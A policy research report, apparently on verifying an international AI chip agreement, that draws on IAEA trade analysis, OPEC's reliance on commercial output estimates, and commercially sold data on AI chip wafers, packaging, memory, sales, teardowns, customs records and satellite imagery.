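Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. P(NSG | HS) is the share of trade under the code that meets one of the group's control specifications, and P(nuclear | NSG) is the share of such goods that goes to nuclear uses. With invented figures, if 2% of the trade under a code meets the specification and 10% of those goods have a nuclear use, then the chance that goods traded under the code meet the specification and have a nuclear use is 0.2%.

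Experts estimated each share only to an order of magnitude, so the result is useful for ranking codes but not for calculating how likely it is that a particular shipment is nuclear. The formula also assumes that controlled goods are equally likely to have a nuclear use whichever country buys them, which an investigator would doubt. After the ranking, the atlas kept only 17 groups of goods, and pressure transducers were not among them. Natural uranium, reactors and fresh fuel ranked highest, while nickel powder and tungsten articles ranked low. The latest edition, *Commodity and country-based views* (Versino, Heine and colleagues, 2026), still cautions that the codes it uses also cover non-nuclear items.

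### The Big Table

Export-control lists and customs codes describe goods differently. A control list may define a transducer by its accuracy and the material of its sensing element, while the customs code identifies it only as an instrument for measuring pressure. An analyst has to match the two descriptions, and the control lists also number their items differently from one another. The Joint Research Centre built a software tool for this, The Big Table, which the IAEA's trade unit adopted.

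The tool holds the main control lists, technical handbooks and the Harmonized System, with tables that connect them. Pressure transducers, for instance, are item 3.A.7 in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The tool links this item to 2B230 in the EU's dual-use list. Experts had already matched 2B230 to customs code 9026.20, so the tool can apply the same code to 3.A.7. An analyst can then look up that code in Comtrade and attach a note for colleagues, for example that only instruments costing about $1,000 are of interest.

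Linking the lists in this way saves a lot of work. When a control list changes, somebody only has to match the new version to the old one, and the tool can then find the customs codes through the existing links. But one controlled item may fall under several codes, one code may cover several controlled items, and a doubtful match between two lists will affect every later match that relies on it.

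The Joint Research Centre later connected the tool to the IAEA's Physical Model, according to *Tools for trade analysis and open source information monitoring for nonproliferation* (2015). The Physical Model is a collection of documents on the technologies a state could use to obtain material for a weapon and the signs each would leave. Renda and colleagues explain that it grades a sign as strong if it is both necessary and sufficient for a particular nuclear activity, medium if it is necessary but not sufficient, and weak if it is neither. Purchases of dual-use goods tend to be weak indicators, so analysts need several that fit together, or better evidence from elsewhere, to make a convincing case.

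### A worked example of mirror statistics

Exporting and importing countries generally report the same trade separately, so an analyst can compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. This comparison, known as mirror statistics, is useful to a verification body because a state under suspicion can falsify its own customs figures but has much less control over its suppliers'.

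Suppose that country A starts selling pressure transducers to country B. All the numbers here are invented. In the first year A records exports of 1,000 devices worth $1,000,000, while B records imports of 700 devices worth $756,000. The analyst asks both countries about the missing 300 and gets these answers:

| | Devices |
|---|---|
| A's recorded exports to B | 1,000 |
| B's recorded imports from A | 700 |
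| Gap | 300 |
| Re-exported from a free-trade zone in B to country C | 110 |
| Left A in December, reached B in January | 120 |
| Entered B's records as flow meters | 60 |
| Still unexplained | 10 |

Re-export explains 110 of the devices, which passed through B without entering its import figures because B's statistics did not cover the zone. Timing explains another 120, which will appear in B's figures for the following year. Another 60 were misclassified when a customs officer or an importer chose the neighbouring code.

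Differences in valuation distort comparisons of dollar totals, though they do not explain any missing devices. Exporters commonly record the price of goods as they leave the country, while importers add freight and insurance. In the example, this raises the recorded value of each device from $1,000 to $1,080. An analyst who compared only the dollar totals would see a gap of about 24%, although 30% of the devices are missing.

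Diversion is worth considering only after allowing for these explanations, and the ten devices they leave unaccounted for could still be a typing error. The 110 that went on to country C may deserve more attention. They have an innocent explanation as far as B is concerned, but it does not show where they ended up. Somebody bought them, and Tarvainen notes that trade controls in free-trade zones "may be minimal at best".

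Figures that match can also be misleading. If the seller and the buyer both describe the transducers as plumbing parts, their records will match. Renda and colleagues list other ways to hide purchases, such as spreading them over several suppliers, buying through intermediaries, mixing them with legitimate orders, or making the equipment domestically. None of these necessarily creates a gap between the exporter's and the importer's figures.

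An analyst also has to choose the right database. The *Nuclear Trade Atlas* uses BACI, a version of the Comtrade data in which CEPII, a French research centre, has reconciled exporters' and importers' reports. This gives a better picture of world trade because it reduces the effect of errors and poor reporting by some countries. But an analyst looking for discrepancies needs the original figures, because reconciling them removes gaps that might be leads.

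### The lack of published cases

There seems to be no published case in which trade records led the IAEA to question a state or led a state to correct its declaration. Mead explains what happens when an analyst finds a discrepancy but gives no example. Tarvainen does not specify what kind of indications the agency had in Libya. Parada and colleagues write that some cases of undeclared nuclear activity began with information from third parties, which is different from an analyst noticing something odd in Comtrade.

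Such cases may well exist, but the agency keeps much of its dealings with states confidential, and a government that has quietly corrected a mistake has no reason to publicize it. Without published cases, outsiders cannot tell how often trade analysis finds something real, or how many hours analysts spend on shipments that turn out to be harmless. The IAEA's experience shows that a verification body can use trade records routinely, but it is much weaker evidence that trade records would reveal a state's cheating on an AI agreement.

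### What states and companies volunteer

Some states send the IAEA trade information that their agreements don't require, through its Voluntary Reporting Scheme. According to Krawec, this may include trade in uranium ore concentrate, details of shipping routes, and transactions too small to fall under the normal rules. A state that owes the agency one report a year can also report every month.

Janssens and colleagues write that the additional protocol's lists drew partly on this voluntary reporting scheme. Some reporting that began as voluntary thus became mandatory for states that accepted the protocol. An AI agreement might develop similarly, although states would have less reason to volunteer information the more they had to hide.

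In 2006 the IAEA also began asking governments for information about attempted purchases. It reasoned that anyone building a secret nuclear programme has to approach suppliers on the open market, and that even an unsuccessful approach leaves a trace. By the end of 2007 the agency had contacted about 20 states. Several were passing on export denials (licences a government had refused) and enquiries that companies had received but not fulfilled. Marinova describes the enquiries as complete and original, and notes that buyers may not adequately declare in them what the goods are for.

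This information can include orders that companies refused, which customs data cannot show because nothing crossed a border. Companies have good reasons to refuse suspicious orders. Tarvainen mentions penalties of up to $100 million, blacklisting and the loss of export privileges. Companies have less reason to tell anyone about the orders they refuse, and a government might be quicker to report a rival's attempted purchases than an ally's. As with other third-party information, the accused state may never see the evidence, because the IAEA promises the participating states a high degree of confidentiality.

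The IAEA's secretariat proposed that the Board extend the arrangement by asking every member state to provide such information, still voluntarily, but the committee that considered the idea could not agree on any specific recommendations. In 2009 the agency was not regularly receiving the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export denials, although the group's members shared them with one another.

Companies also know a great deal that never appears in an enquiry or on a customs form. *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation* (Stewart, 2014) divides trade data into five categories, one of which is information that businesses hold about their products, customers and markets. IAEA analysts get some of this information from public business directories, which they use to find manufacturers in a country and work out what each one makes. A directory can show that a factory produces valves, but not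 how many it produced last year.

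## How OPEC uses commercial estimates to judge members' output

Several companies sell estimates of how much oil each OPEC country pumped in the previous month. OPEC's governments regularly compare these estimates with official output figures and act on the difference. This practice is the closest working precedent for checking a state's declared chip production against market research.

Unlike the IAEA, which is a neutral inspectorate, OPEC is a producers' group that polices its own quotas. The ministers who choose the firms that estimate output come from the countries those firms assess. OPEC has no inspectors to send to an oilfield when the figures disagree. Its quotas exist to manage the oil market, so a false figure costs the other members money but doesn't threaten their security. A member that dislikes its quota can also leave, as Angola did in 2024.

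### From an estimate to a compensation plan

A quota limits how many barrels of oil a country may pump each day. Most quotas are now part of a wider agreement between OPEC and a group of other producers led by Russia, together known as OPEC+. OPEC members report their output to the secretariat in Vienna, which calls these reports "direct communication", and each country decides how to calculate its own figure. Outside firms, which OPEC calls "secondary sources", estimate the same output independently. OPEC averages their estimates to judge who has complied, and a committee of ministers then reviews the results.

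OPEC's use of commercial estimates is a legacy of old disputes over how much oil members said they were producing, according to Reuters' *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan* (2025). Whether members appear to be within their quotas can still depend on which figures are used. For January to October 2024, members' own reports put their output 285,000 barrels a day below their quotas, while the average of the secondary sources put it 206,000 barrels a day above them, according to *Cheating in OPEC* (Jennings, 2024).

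A country that has overproduced is supposed to make up for it by pumping less later, and OPEC has published schedules for these cuts since July 2024. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (September 2025) reported that six countries had exceeded their targets by a combined average of 252,000 barrels a day since the start of 2024. They promised to stay an average of about 434,000 barrels a day below their targets until June 2026.

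Through these plans, commercial estimates can create a public obligation for a government, but they can't make the government meet it. The September schedule set cuts of 256,000 barrels a day for January 2026. By early February, new plans from four of the countries had raised the January figure to 659,000, according to Rigzone's *OPEC+ 8 Reaffirm Decision to Pause Output Hikes* (2026). Either the countries had overproduced further or they had put off earlier cuts.

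### How the firms arrive at a figure

Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018), of KAPSARC, a research centre in Riyadh, interviewed the secondary sources about their methods. Their paper, *OPEC Oil Production Data*, was by their account the first on the subject. There were six sources at the time. Platts and Argus report oil prices, Energy Intelligence is a news agency, and IHS Markit is a consultancy. The other two were public bodies: the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-consuming countries and is unrelated to the IAEA.

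National oil companies guard their figures for what comes out of the wells, so the firms usually have to work backwards:

production = exports + domestic consumption + additions to stocks

Exports are the easiest part of output to estimate, because OPEC's members send almost all of them by tanker. The firms collect loading schedules, talk to port officials and follow ships' broadcast signals. These signals give a ship's identity and position but not its cargo, so tracking companies commonly assume a standard load for each class of tanker, such as two million barrels for a very large crude carrier. Estimates are also harder to make when a tanker loads in more than one country or switches off its transponder.

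Domestic consumption is harder to estimate. Refineries use a fairly steady amount, but Saudi power stations burned from 300,000 barrels a day in months of low demand to 650,000 at the height of summer. Saudi Arabia published the exact amount two months late, so the firms had to guess from earlier years. Iraq published nothing on its power stations.

Changes in stocks are even harder to estimate. Some storage tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, and satellite companies can estimate how full these tanks are from the shadow inside the rim. This method doesn't work for tanks with fixed roofs or for underground storage. The IEA generally ignored stock changes in its estimates, according to its published definition.

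The firms fill the gaps by asking people. An official might give an exact figure, or only say that output was "a bit more than last month". The results are better for some countries than for others. Firms that employ journalists put more work into countries in the news, and they usually showed Qatar's output as flat, missing occasional shutdowns. Iran was in the news, but its officials didn't talk to the media and it tightly controlled its shipping data.

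The firms did not always count the same thing either. OPEC's quotas leave out condensate, a very light oil, but the boundary between condensate and light crude is unclear. From 2016 the IEA counted the output of two large Nigerian fields, Agbami and Akpo, as condensate, while Energy Intelligence continued to include that output in its figures for Nigeria. Two firms could therefore agree on how much oil the fields produced and still disagree about whether Nigeria had kept to its quota.

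Mollet and Al Muhanna concluded that outsiders could not verify any of the data. In 2016 the sources' monthly estimates of OPEC's total output differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, between 4% and 5% of the total, and they found no difference in method that would explain the gap. Many of the firms also consulted one another before publishing, so even close agreement could reflect a shared error. Yet they found no better alternative. Ship tracking and satellite analysis have probably improved since 2018, but outsiders still have no reliable measurement to test the estimates against.

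A body checking AI chips could be in a better position if it had inspectors at declared plants. It could compare each research firm's estimates for those plants with the inspectors' counts and learn roughly how wrong each firm tends to be, at least about declared plants.

Governments have reason to under-report when they are overproducing and to over-report when they are negotiating for a higher quota, so a member's own figure is not a safe test of the firms' estimates. Iraq's oil ministry, for example, reported steadier output than real oilfields produce. Mollet and Al Muhanna noticed that it had reported 4.36 million barrels a day for every month since September 2017, apart from a difference of 2,000 barrels a day in one month.

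### How the panel changed

OPEC has changed its panel of secondary sources twice since the KAPSARC study:

| Period | Secondary sources |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Platts, Argus, Energy Intelligence, IHS Markit, EIA, IEA |
| From March 2022 | Platts, Argus, Energy Intelligence, IHS Markit, EIA, Wood Mackenzie, Rystad |
| From February 2025 | Platts, Argus, Energy Intelligence, IHS Markit, Wood Mackenzie, Kpler, OilX, ESAI |

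Ministers voted to drop the IEA on 31 March 2022. Delegates told S&P Global (2022) that a bias against fossil fuels had tainted the agency's data. They cited its plan for reaching net-zero emissions, which called for an end to investment in new oil and gas production. They were also annoyed that its director kept urging OPEC+ to pump more. One person familiar with the discussions said the agency's figures changed often and differed from those of other respected agencies. The IEA replied that its information was rigorous and objective, and made its monthly OPEC+ figures free to the public.

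(S&P Global had an interest in this story. It owned both Platts and IHS Markit, so one company now supplied two of the seven estimates.)

The complaint about straying figures is the most worrying for anyone who wants to copy the system. An estimate that differs from the rest may be careless, or it may be the only one that is right. If a firm can lose its place for being an outlier, the others have a reason to keep their estimates close together. A place on the panel is also valuable to firms. Energy Aspects (2025), which owns OilX, called its selection a "prestigious recognition".

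On 3 February 2025 the ministers' committee replaced Rystad and the EIA with Kpler, OilX and ESAI. The decision was unanimous, according to the trade publication MEES. The official statement said only that the change followed "thorough analysis from the OPEC Secretariat". *OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data* (Reuters, 2025) cites a source who said that the EIA had not been communicating the information OPEC needed, and that politics had played no part. That may be true, although President Trump had just been calling on OPEC to lower prices. The Reuters article gives no reason for dropping Rystad.

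With the EIA gone, no public body was left on the panel. The remaining firms sell data and analysis to the oil industry, and some of their customers are presumably companies that member countries own.

As of early December, OPEC does not appear to have announced any further change to the panel in 2026. OPEC still credited the figures in its March report to "available secondary sources" (OPEC, 2026), and Argus Media described itself as one of them when it reported the averages for July. The bigger change was the departure of the United Arab Emirates from both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May.

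### When a change of panel changes the verdict

Suppose a country has a quota of 10.1 million barrels a day, and seven firms estimate its output at 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 10.4 and 10.6 million. The average is 10.2 million, so the country has exceeded its quota by 100,000 barrels a day and owes compensation.

The group now replaces the two firms with the highest estimates with three new ones, which put the country's output at 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1. The average of the eight estimates is 10.06, so the country is within its quota without having cut production. Dropping the two high firms alone would have been enough, because the remaining five estimates average 10.08.

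The new panel also looks more reliable, because its estimates run only from 10.0 to 10.2, while the old panel's ran from 10.0 to 10.6. Someone who saw only the new figures might conclude that the firms had become better at measuring the country's output.

A verification body could reduce the problem by using the median, the middle estimate when all the estimates are ranked. In this example the median falls only from 10.1 to 10.05, and the country is within its quota with either panel. But the median still depends on which firms are on the panel, and it would not help if most of them made the same mistake. Choosing the panel before the period under review begins, and keeping it unchanged during that period, would be safer. When the body replaced a firm, it could calculate results from both the old and new panels for a year and publish both.

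The choice of source can greatly change how far members appear to exceed their quotas. According to Jennings, IEA data put OPEC+ 494,000 barrels a day over its quotas in the first ten months of 2024, while the average of the secondary sources put it only 3,000 over. For the United Arab Emirates, the figures were 323,000 and 30,000. The gap remained in June 2025, when the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) estimated the country's output at 3.47 million barrels a day. OPEC's secondary-source average was 3.05 million, according to Informist's *OPEC retains global oil demand growth estimate for 2025, 2026*.

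But the IEA's removal explains only part of the gap. If the IEA had been an eighth source in 2024, with the same weight as each of the other seven, the average for OPEC+ would have risen from 3,000 to about 64,000 barrels a day over quota, and the average for the Emirates from 30,000 to about 67,000. These increases are noticeable but far smaller than the gap between the IEA's estimates and everyone else's. These figures don't show whether the IEA or the panel was closer to the truth.

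### Saudi Arabia's stored oil

In July 2025 Saudi Arabia asked the firms to submit its "supply to market" for June instead of its production, according to people at several of them cited in Energy Connects' *Saudis Ask OPEC Watchers for Data Change to Meet Quota* (2025), a republished Bloomberg story. This would exclude oil that had gone into storage and lower the figure by about 400,000 barrels a day. The kingdom's quota was 9.37 million barrels a day, and in June it had pumped more oil than usual in case the war between Israel and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the main route out of the Gulf.

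The Saudi energy ministry said publicly that it had complied with its quota and that the extra oil had gone into storage at home and abroad rather than being sold. According to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia reaffirms OPEC+ compliance as June crude supply hits 9.35 million* (2025), the ministry also said it had formally briefed all eight secondary sources on the June data. It presented the briefing as transparency, but this also meant that the country under review was giving its own figures to the firms supposed to check them.

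At least two of the firms kept estimating production in their own publications. Argus Media's *Saudi Arabia leads June Opec production increase* put production 380,000 barrels a day above the target and mentioned the supply figure separately. Platts's estimate was lower but still above the target, according to S&P Global's *OPEC sees strong demand for its barrels, despite trimming 'call' on OPEC+* (2025).

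| Saudi Arabia, June 2025 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Quota | 9.37 |
| Production, as Saudi Arabia reported it | 9.75 |
| Supply to market, as Saudi Arabia reported it | 9.36 |
| Production, Argus estimate | 9.75 |
| Production, Platts estimate | 9.54 |
| Production, IEA estimate | 9.8 |
| OPEC's published average of secondary sources | 9.36 |

OPEC's average is hard to reconcile with the firms' published figures. If OPEC gave the eight estimates equal weight and used the published ones from Argus and Platts, the other six must have averaged about 9.26 million. That is lower than even the Saudi supply figure, and it's difficult to see why six firms would have estimated so low. More likely, some firms gave OPEC a different number from the one they published, or OPEC used supply figures in place of production estimates. Neither OPEC nor the firms seem to have publicly explained the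 discrepancy.

OPEC disclosed separate Saudi figures for production and supply in an unusual footnote beside the country's self-reported number, according to OilPrice.com's *OPEC+ Oil Production Fell Short of Targeted Hike in June*. But the average that OPEC uses to judge compliance was within the quota. In September, Argus reported that Saudi Arabia had no overproduction left to make up for.

OPEC used the supply measure for Saudi Arabia again in July, when the figure was about 9.5 million barrels a day, according to Enterprise. The measure did not help Saudi Arabia that month, because production was lower, at 9.2 million, as Business Recorder (2025) reported from official Saudi data. Over the two months, production averaged about 9.47 million barrels a day and supply about 9.43 million, both close to the average target of about 9.45 million.

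The Saudi argument therefore had some logic, but the kingdom made it after the month was over, and only for itself. A country that could choose its measure each month would always report the lower number, using supply when its stocks were growing and production when they were shrinking. Saudi stocks shrank in June 2018, for example, when the kingdom supplied more oil than it pumped, according to E&P's *Saudi Arabia raised oil output 500,000 bbl/d June*.

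An agreement on AI chips would need to settle in advance when a chip counts as produced. That might be when the wafer leaves the fab, when the packaging plant finishes the chip, when it passes its tests or when somebody buys it. If only sales counted, a state could stockpile chips, declare none and install them all later. The body would also have to make sure that the research firms were estimating what states had to declare.

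### Consultants and capacity

OPEC+ has since also given outside firms the job of assessing how much oil each country can sustainably produce. It sets each country's quota from a baseline, so a country with a higher baseline can usually pump more. In May 2025 the group told the secretariat to develop a method for these assessments, and in November it approved a plan to use the results for the 2027 baselines.

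The American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton was to assess 19 of the 22 members. The other three, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, were treated differently for political reasons. They were under American sanctions and objected to an American firm, Reuters reported, and the sanctions might also have made the work difficult. OPEC+ looked for a different firm for Russia and Venezuela. For Iran, Argus Media reported, it would use the secondary sources' estimates of output for August to October 2026. Those estimates are a poor guide to Iran's capacity because the United States and Israel had attacked the country earlier in the year.

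Capacity is also harder to check than output, because it is what a country could pump if it wanted to. By the end of 2025, OPEC+ had been limiting production for more than five years, so the consultants had to judge capacity without recent examples of unrestricted output.

Iraq rejected its result in November 2026. The consultants put its capacity at about 4.92 million barrels a day, according to an Iraqi government spokesman cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«أوبك بلس» يعتمد نتائج مراجعة القدرات الإنتاجية مرجعاً لخطوط الأساس في 2027* (2026). Iraq's oil minister told OPEC in a letter that the country could reach 5.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. Days later, a deputy prime minister said Iraq was seeking a quota of 5.9 million, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to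 raise oil quota to 5.9 million* (2026). The IEA, which OPEC had dropped for its supposed bias, estimated Iraq's sustainable capacity at 4.87 million, close to the consultants' figure. Both estimates could be wrong, but Iraq's case would be stronger if its own number hadn't changed.

On 29 November OPEC+ endorsed the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines but put off any decision on new output levels until June 2027, unless ministers agree sooner. Countries that wanted further talks with the consultants have until the end of March, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns*. The group didn't publish each country's results or name the countries that objected, as Libnanews' *OPEC+* pointed out. Members can therefore keep bargaining over the numbers in private, and outsiders can't tell whether the final baselines follow the consultants'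 work.

Iraq's monthly reports had changed too. For October it declared output of 4.888 million barrels a day, while the secondary sources estimated 4.491 million, according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of production capacity*. Its quota was 4.431 million, so Iraq was admitting to a much larger breach than the firms had found. Iraq's figure may have been correct, but a country that wants to prove it can pump more than 5 million barrels a day also gains from reporting high production.

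An AI agreement that based each state's allowance on its existing chip production would also give states a reason to exaggerate their production until the allowance was fixed and to understate it afterwards. A verification body would need independent estimates before the limits took effect, and it would have to treat a declaration that looked too high as seriously as one that looked too low.

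## What is sold about AI chip production, and on what terms

### What the AI proposals say about outside data

Proposals for verifying AI agreements contain little about the data that companies sell. *How to Catch a GPU* sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the eight would track chip production and six would use satellite surveillance, but no category covers buying market research. The survey groups similar measures, so a broader category may include a passing suggestion to buy data, but buying data doesn't seem to be a main part of any of the eight proposals.

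*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance with an agreement, five of which need little or no access to the suspected state. Two of those five use information that is also sold commercially. Satellites, including commercial ones, could detect an undeclared data centre by its cooling equipment or heat. Customs records could show that a country was importing far more AI processors than its declared facilities needed.

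But Wasil and colleagues have governments in mind. Their precedent for customs analysis is Blue Lantern, a programme in which the US State Department checks foreign buyers of American arms before it grants an export licence and after the goods ship. The department can refuse the licence if a buyer won't answer its questions. A verification body that subscribed to customs data might see the same shipment, but it would have no such power over the buyer.

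Harack, Trager and colleagues also give the job to states in *Verification for International AI Governance*. One of the first steps they recommend is for states to keep better track of AI chips and the machines that make them. They expect outside observation to reveal another country's activities in broad outline, such as its investment in computing and power supply. This makes it harder for a state to leave a site out of its declaration, but helps much less in finding out what the computers are doing.

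*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for following chips through their supply chain rather than searching for hidden data centres. Developers may be able to spread the training of one model over many small sites, which are hard to find, whereas the chips come from a handful of factories. Under one of the proposed measures, intelligence agencies and an international body would both track components and equipment. The report estimates that this could be ready in one to three years but leaves the method to future work. Market research is one possible method.

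Krawec proposes an open-source database that would contain only information that is already public. Krawec considers it far more feasible than compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre, because nobody yet has the power to demand such lists.

Most of these papers assume that powerful states will do the monitoring or that inspectors will be inside the factories. If inspectors count every chip as it leaves the line, an outside estimate adds little. Purchased data would be more useful to a body that had declarations but few inspectors, or that needed a rough estimate of production before states had agreed to inspections.

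### Wafers, packaging and memory

Many published figures on AI chips come from a few market research firms. For example, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chain chokepoints, cites Counterpoint Research for market shares in high-bandwidth memory, TrendForce for those in advanced packaging and Yole for those in chipmaking equipment.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, sells a more detailed product. Its *Accelerator & HBM Model* (an accelerator is a processor designed for AI) estimates how many wafers manufacturers start, and the number, type and maker of memory stacks. It also covers packaging volumes at TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE, and the share of packaged chips that work. Customers get the model as an Excel workbook with an online dashboard.

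Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, publishes two related datasets for free. One estimates sales of finished chips, and the other estimates how much of the world's supply of wafers, packaging and memory went into those chips.

| | SemiAnalysis, accelerator model | Epoch AI, chip sales | Epoch AI, chip components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and others | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei, Cambricon | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon |
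| Period | 2021 onwards, with forecasts to 2030 | 2022 onwards for Nvidia, later for the rest | 2024 and 2025 |
| Interval | Quarterly | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Price | On application to the sales team | Free | Free |

Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating components. For wafers, it divides the revenue that TSMC reports for each production process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process, the most advanced in the dataset. At $20,000 a wafer, that makes about 400,000 wafers. Epoch considers prices from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible, which gives a range of about 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated about 385,000.

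To get a world total, Epoch assumes that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of global capacity for 5-nanometre and finer processes. TSMC made roughly 976,000 wafers on these processes in that quarter. All other manufacturers together therefore made about 51,000 if TSMC had 95% of the total, or about 172,000 if it had 85%. The output of a state's own fab would be part of that remainder, so the estimate would be useless for checking the state's declaration. The estimate also leaves out older processes, although Huawei has had AI processors made on a 7-nanometre process.

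Packaging is harder to estimate because TSMC does not directly disclose its capacity. Epoch takes year-end figures from TrendForce and two trade publications, DigiTimes and SemiWiki, and assumes steady growth between them, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Factories add machines in batches, so the estimate for any one quarter partly reflects that assumption. Capacity also differs from output, and a verification body that assumed full use would overestimate the number of chips if a packaging line stood idle.

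For memory, Epoch divides one supplier's revenue by that supplier's share of the market:

world market = supplier's HBM revenue / supplier's market share

A supplier's revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from company disclosures, and its market share comes from Counterpoint. If a supplier earned $2 billion in a quarter, the whole market would be worth $10 billion if its share was 20%, but $11.1 billion if its share was 18%. Epoch has more confidence in its annual totals than in any single quarter.

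Epoch gives the result in dollars to compare it with published estimates of the market's size. A verification body would want the number of memory stacks. To convert dollars into stacks, it would have to estimate a price for each generation of memory, which adds another source of error. SemiAnalysis estimates stacks directly, which may be worth paying for.

Vendors estimate production by company, while declarations would come from states. TSMC has factories in Taiwan, Japan, China and the United States, so even a perfect figure for the company would have to be split by country before it could be compared with a declaration.

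### Finished chips

Epoch AI's shipment tracker estimates how many finished chips each designer has sold. It draws on earnings reports, other company disclosures, analysts' work and media reports, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia discloses more than the other designers. Epoch AI has no exact sales figures for most chips and describes all its numbers as estimates.

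Epoch's sales data includes two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon, but its component data includes no Chinese designers. A body using only the free data would have an estimate of Huawei's sales but could not check it against Huawei's use of wafers and memory. *AI Chip Sales* also concentrates on the largest designers. This is sensible for measuring the world's computing power, since they account for most of it, but a state trying to avoid attention might prefer a small supplier.

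The dataset's first release put the world total at over 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). H100-equivalents weight each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's H100 processor, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This unit would suit an agreement that limited computing power, but if states had to declare a number of chips, the body would need the raw count.

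Sales can also differ a good deal from production. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 processors in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once the United States approved the exports. A tracker that counted only sales would have missed all of them. Epoch tries to include such stocks in its component estimates by using the inventory values in Nvidia's accounts, which it converts to numbers of chips by estimating what each chip cost to make.

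Even when chips are sold without delay, sales data can place their production in the wrong year. Epoch assumes that a chip's processor wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. If a company sold 1.3 million chips evenly over the first quarter of a year, the wafers for about one million of them would have been finished in the previous year. A state that honestly declared its finished wafers could therefore appear to be off by a million chips when the body compared its declaration with sales.

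Trackers can also help identify who has the chips. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator Industry Model* estimates shipments to more than 60 large customers, including Chinese cloud companies, and how many chips each has installed. If a state declared that its companies owned far fewer chips than the model estimates, the verification body would have reason to ask about the difference.

As with customs records, different sellers can offer the same numbers. GDELT Cloud, a data service, includes Epoch's free chip sales data in two of its paid plans.

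### Teardowns

Yole and the Canadian company TechInsights sell chip teardown reports. Technicians open a chip's package, photograph and measure the dies inside, and work out who made them and with what process. The report gives the number of processor dies and memory stacks in one chip. A verification body needs those numbers to convert an estimate of parts into an estimate of chips.

A teardown can also reveal where a part came from. In 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, although American export rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. In this case, commercial research produced a lead that official records had not.

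A teardown describes only the chip examined. It can't show how many others like it exist, and the chip may be old stock from a factory that has since moved on to a different design. Teardowns don't follow a regular schedule because the firm must first obtain a chip, which is easy for a product on general sale and much harder for one that a state makes for its own military. But a second laboratory can repeat the work on another specimen, so teardowns are much easier to check than production estimates.

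### Customs records

Panjiva, ImportGenius and Descartes Datamyne sell searchable shipment records, which a customer could use to look for a packaging plant's suppliers. AI chips are light and valuable, so they usually travel by air, but the United States releases information only from ships' manifests, not aircraft manifests. A federal appeals court upheld this policy in 2020 after trade data companies sued. The American records that the three companies sell are therefore much better for tracking heavy equipment that arrives by sea than finished processors that arrive by plane. Some other countries' customs records do include air freight, but the product codes may be too broad to separate AI processors from other chips.

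Customs records may be more useful for tracking the machines that make chips. A large tool leaves the supplier's factory in several crates, needs specialists to install it, and then produces chips for years. A body that knew which tools had entered a country could estimate the maximum output of that country's fabs, though a state with its own toolmakers would again be harder to check.

### Satellite images of factories and data centres

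Planet, Vantor and Airbus sell satellite images that could help monitor chip factories and data centres. Planet photographs most of the world's land about once a day at fairly low resolution, and customers can order sharper images of a particular place.

Satellite images are more useful for data centres than for fabs. Analysts can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment, but they can't measure a fab's output from the images. *How to Catch a GPU* describes satellite surveillance as reliable for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Below that size, a data centre may be hard to tell from an ordinary building.

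According to the same paper, Epoch had used open sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. But the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total, or about three million chips. These figures suggest that it is much easier to learn who bought the chips than where they are. Epoch was looking only for large sites, though, so a verification body with more money and staff could probably find more.

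Some research firms combine images with other evidence and sell the result. SemiAnalysis' *Core Research* lists tracking AI clusters and mapping cross-border logistics among its work. Customers get conclusions that their own analysts would take a long time to reach, but they may find it harder to separate what the firm saw from what it inferred.

These products are unlikely to contain much information about the black market. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends monitoring smuggling networks and chip repair shops, since someone could gradually build an unmonitored cluster from the chips that pass through them. A tracker based on company revenue would count those chips when they were first sold but would not record where they went afterwards.

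### What the body could do with the data

Market research firms commonly license their work for internal use by a limited number of people. A standard subscription would probably not be enough for a verification body, which has to show its evidence to member governments, let the accused state answer, and keep the file for years in case the dispute continues. An ordinary customer, such as an investment fund trading on a forecast, does not need to do these things.

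SemiAnalysis sells its industry models only to "institutional customers", which would presumably include an international organisation. The organisation would have to establish whether the customer was its secretariat alone or also its member states. If 100 governments could read the models, some would pass them to their own chip companies, and SemiAnalysis would lose sales. A firm might therefore charge far more for a licence that covered member states, or refuse to sell one.

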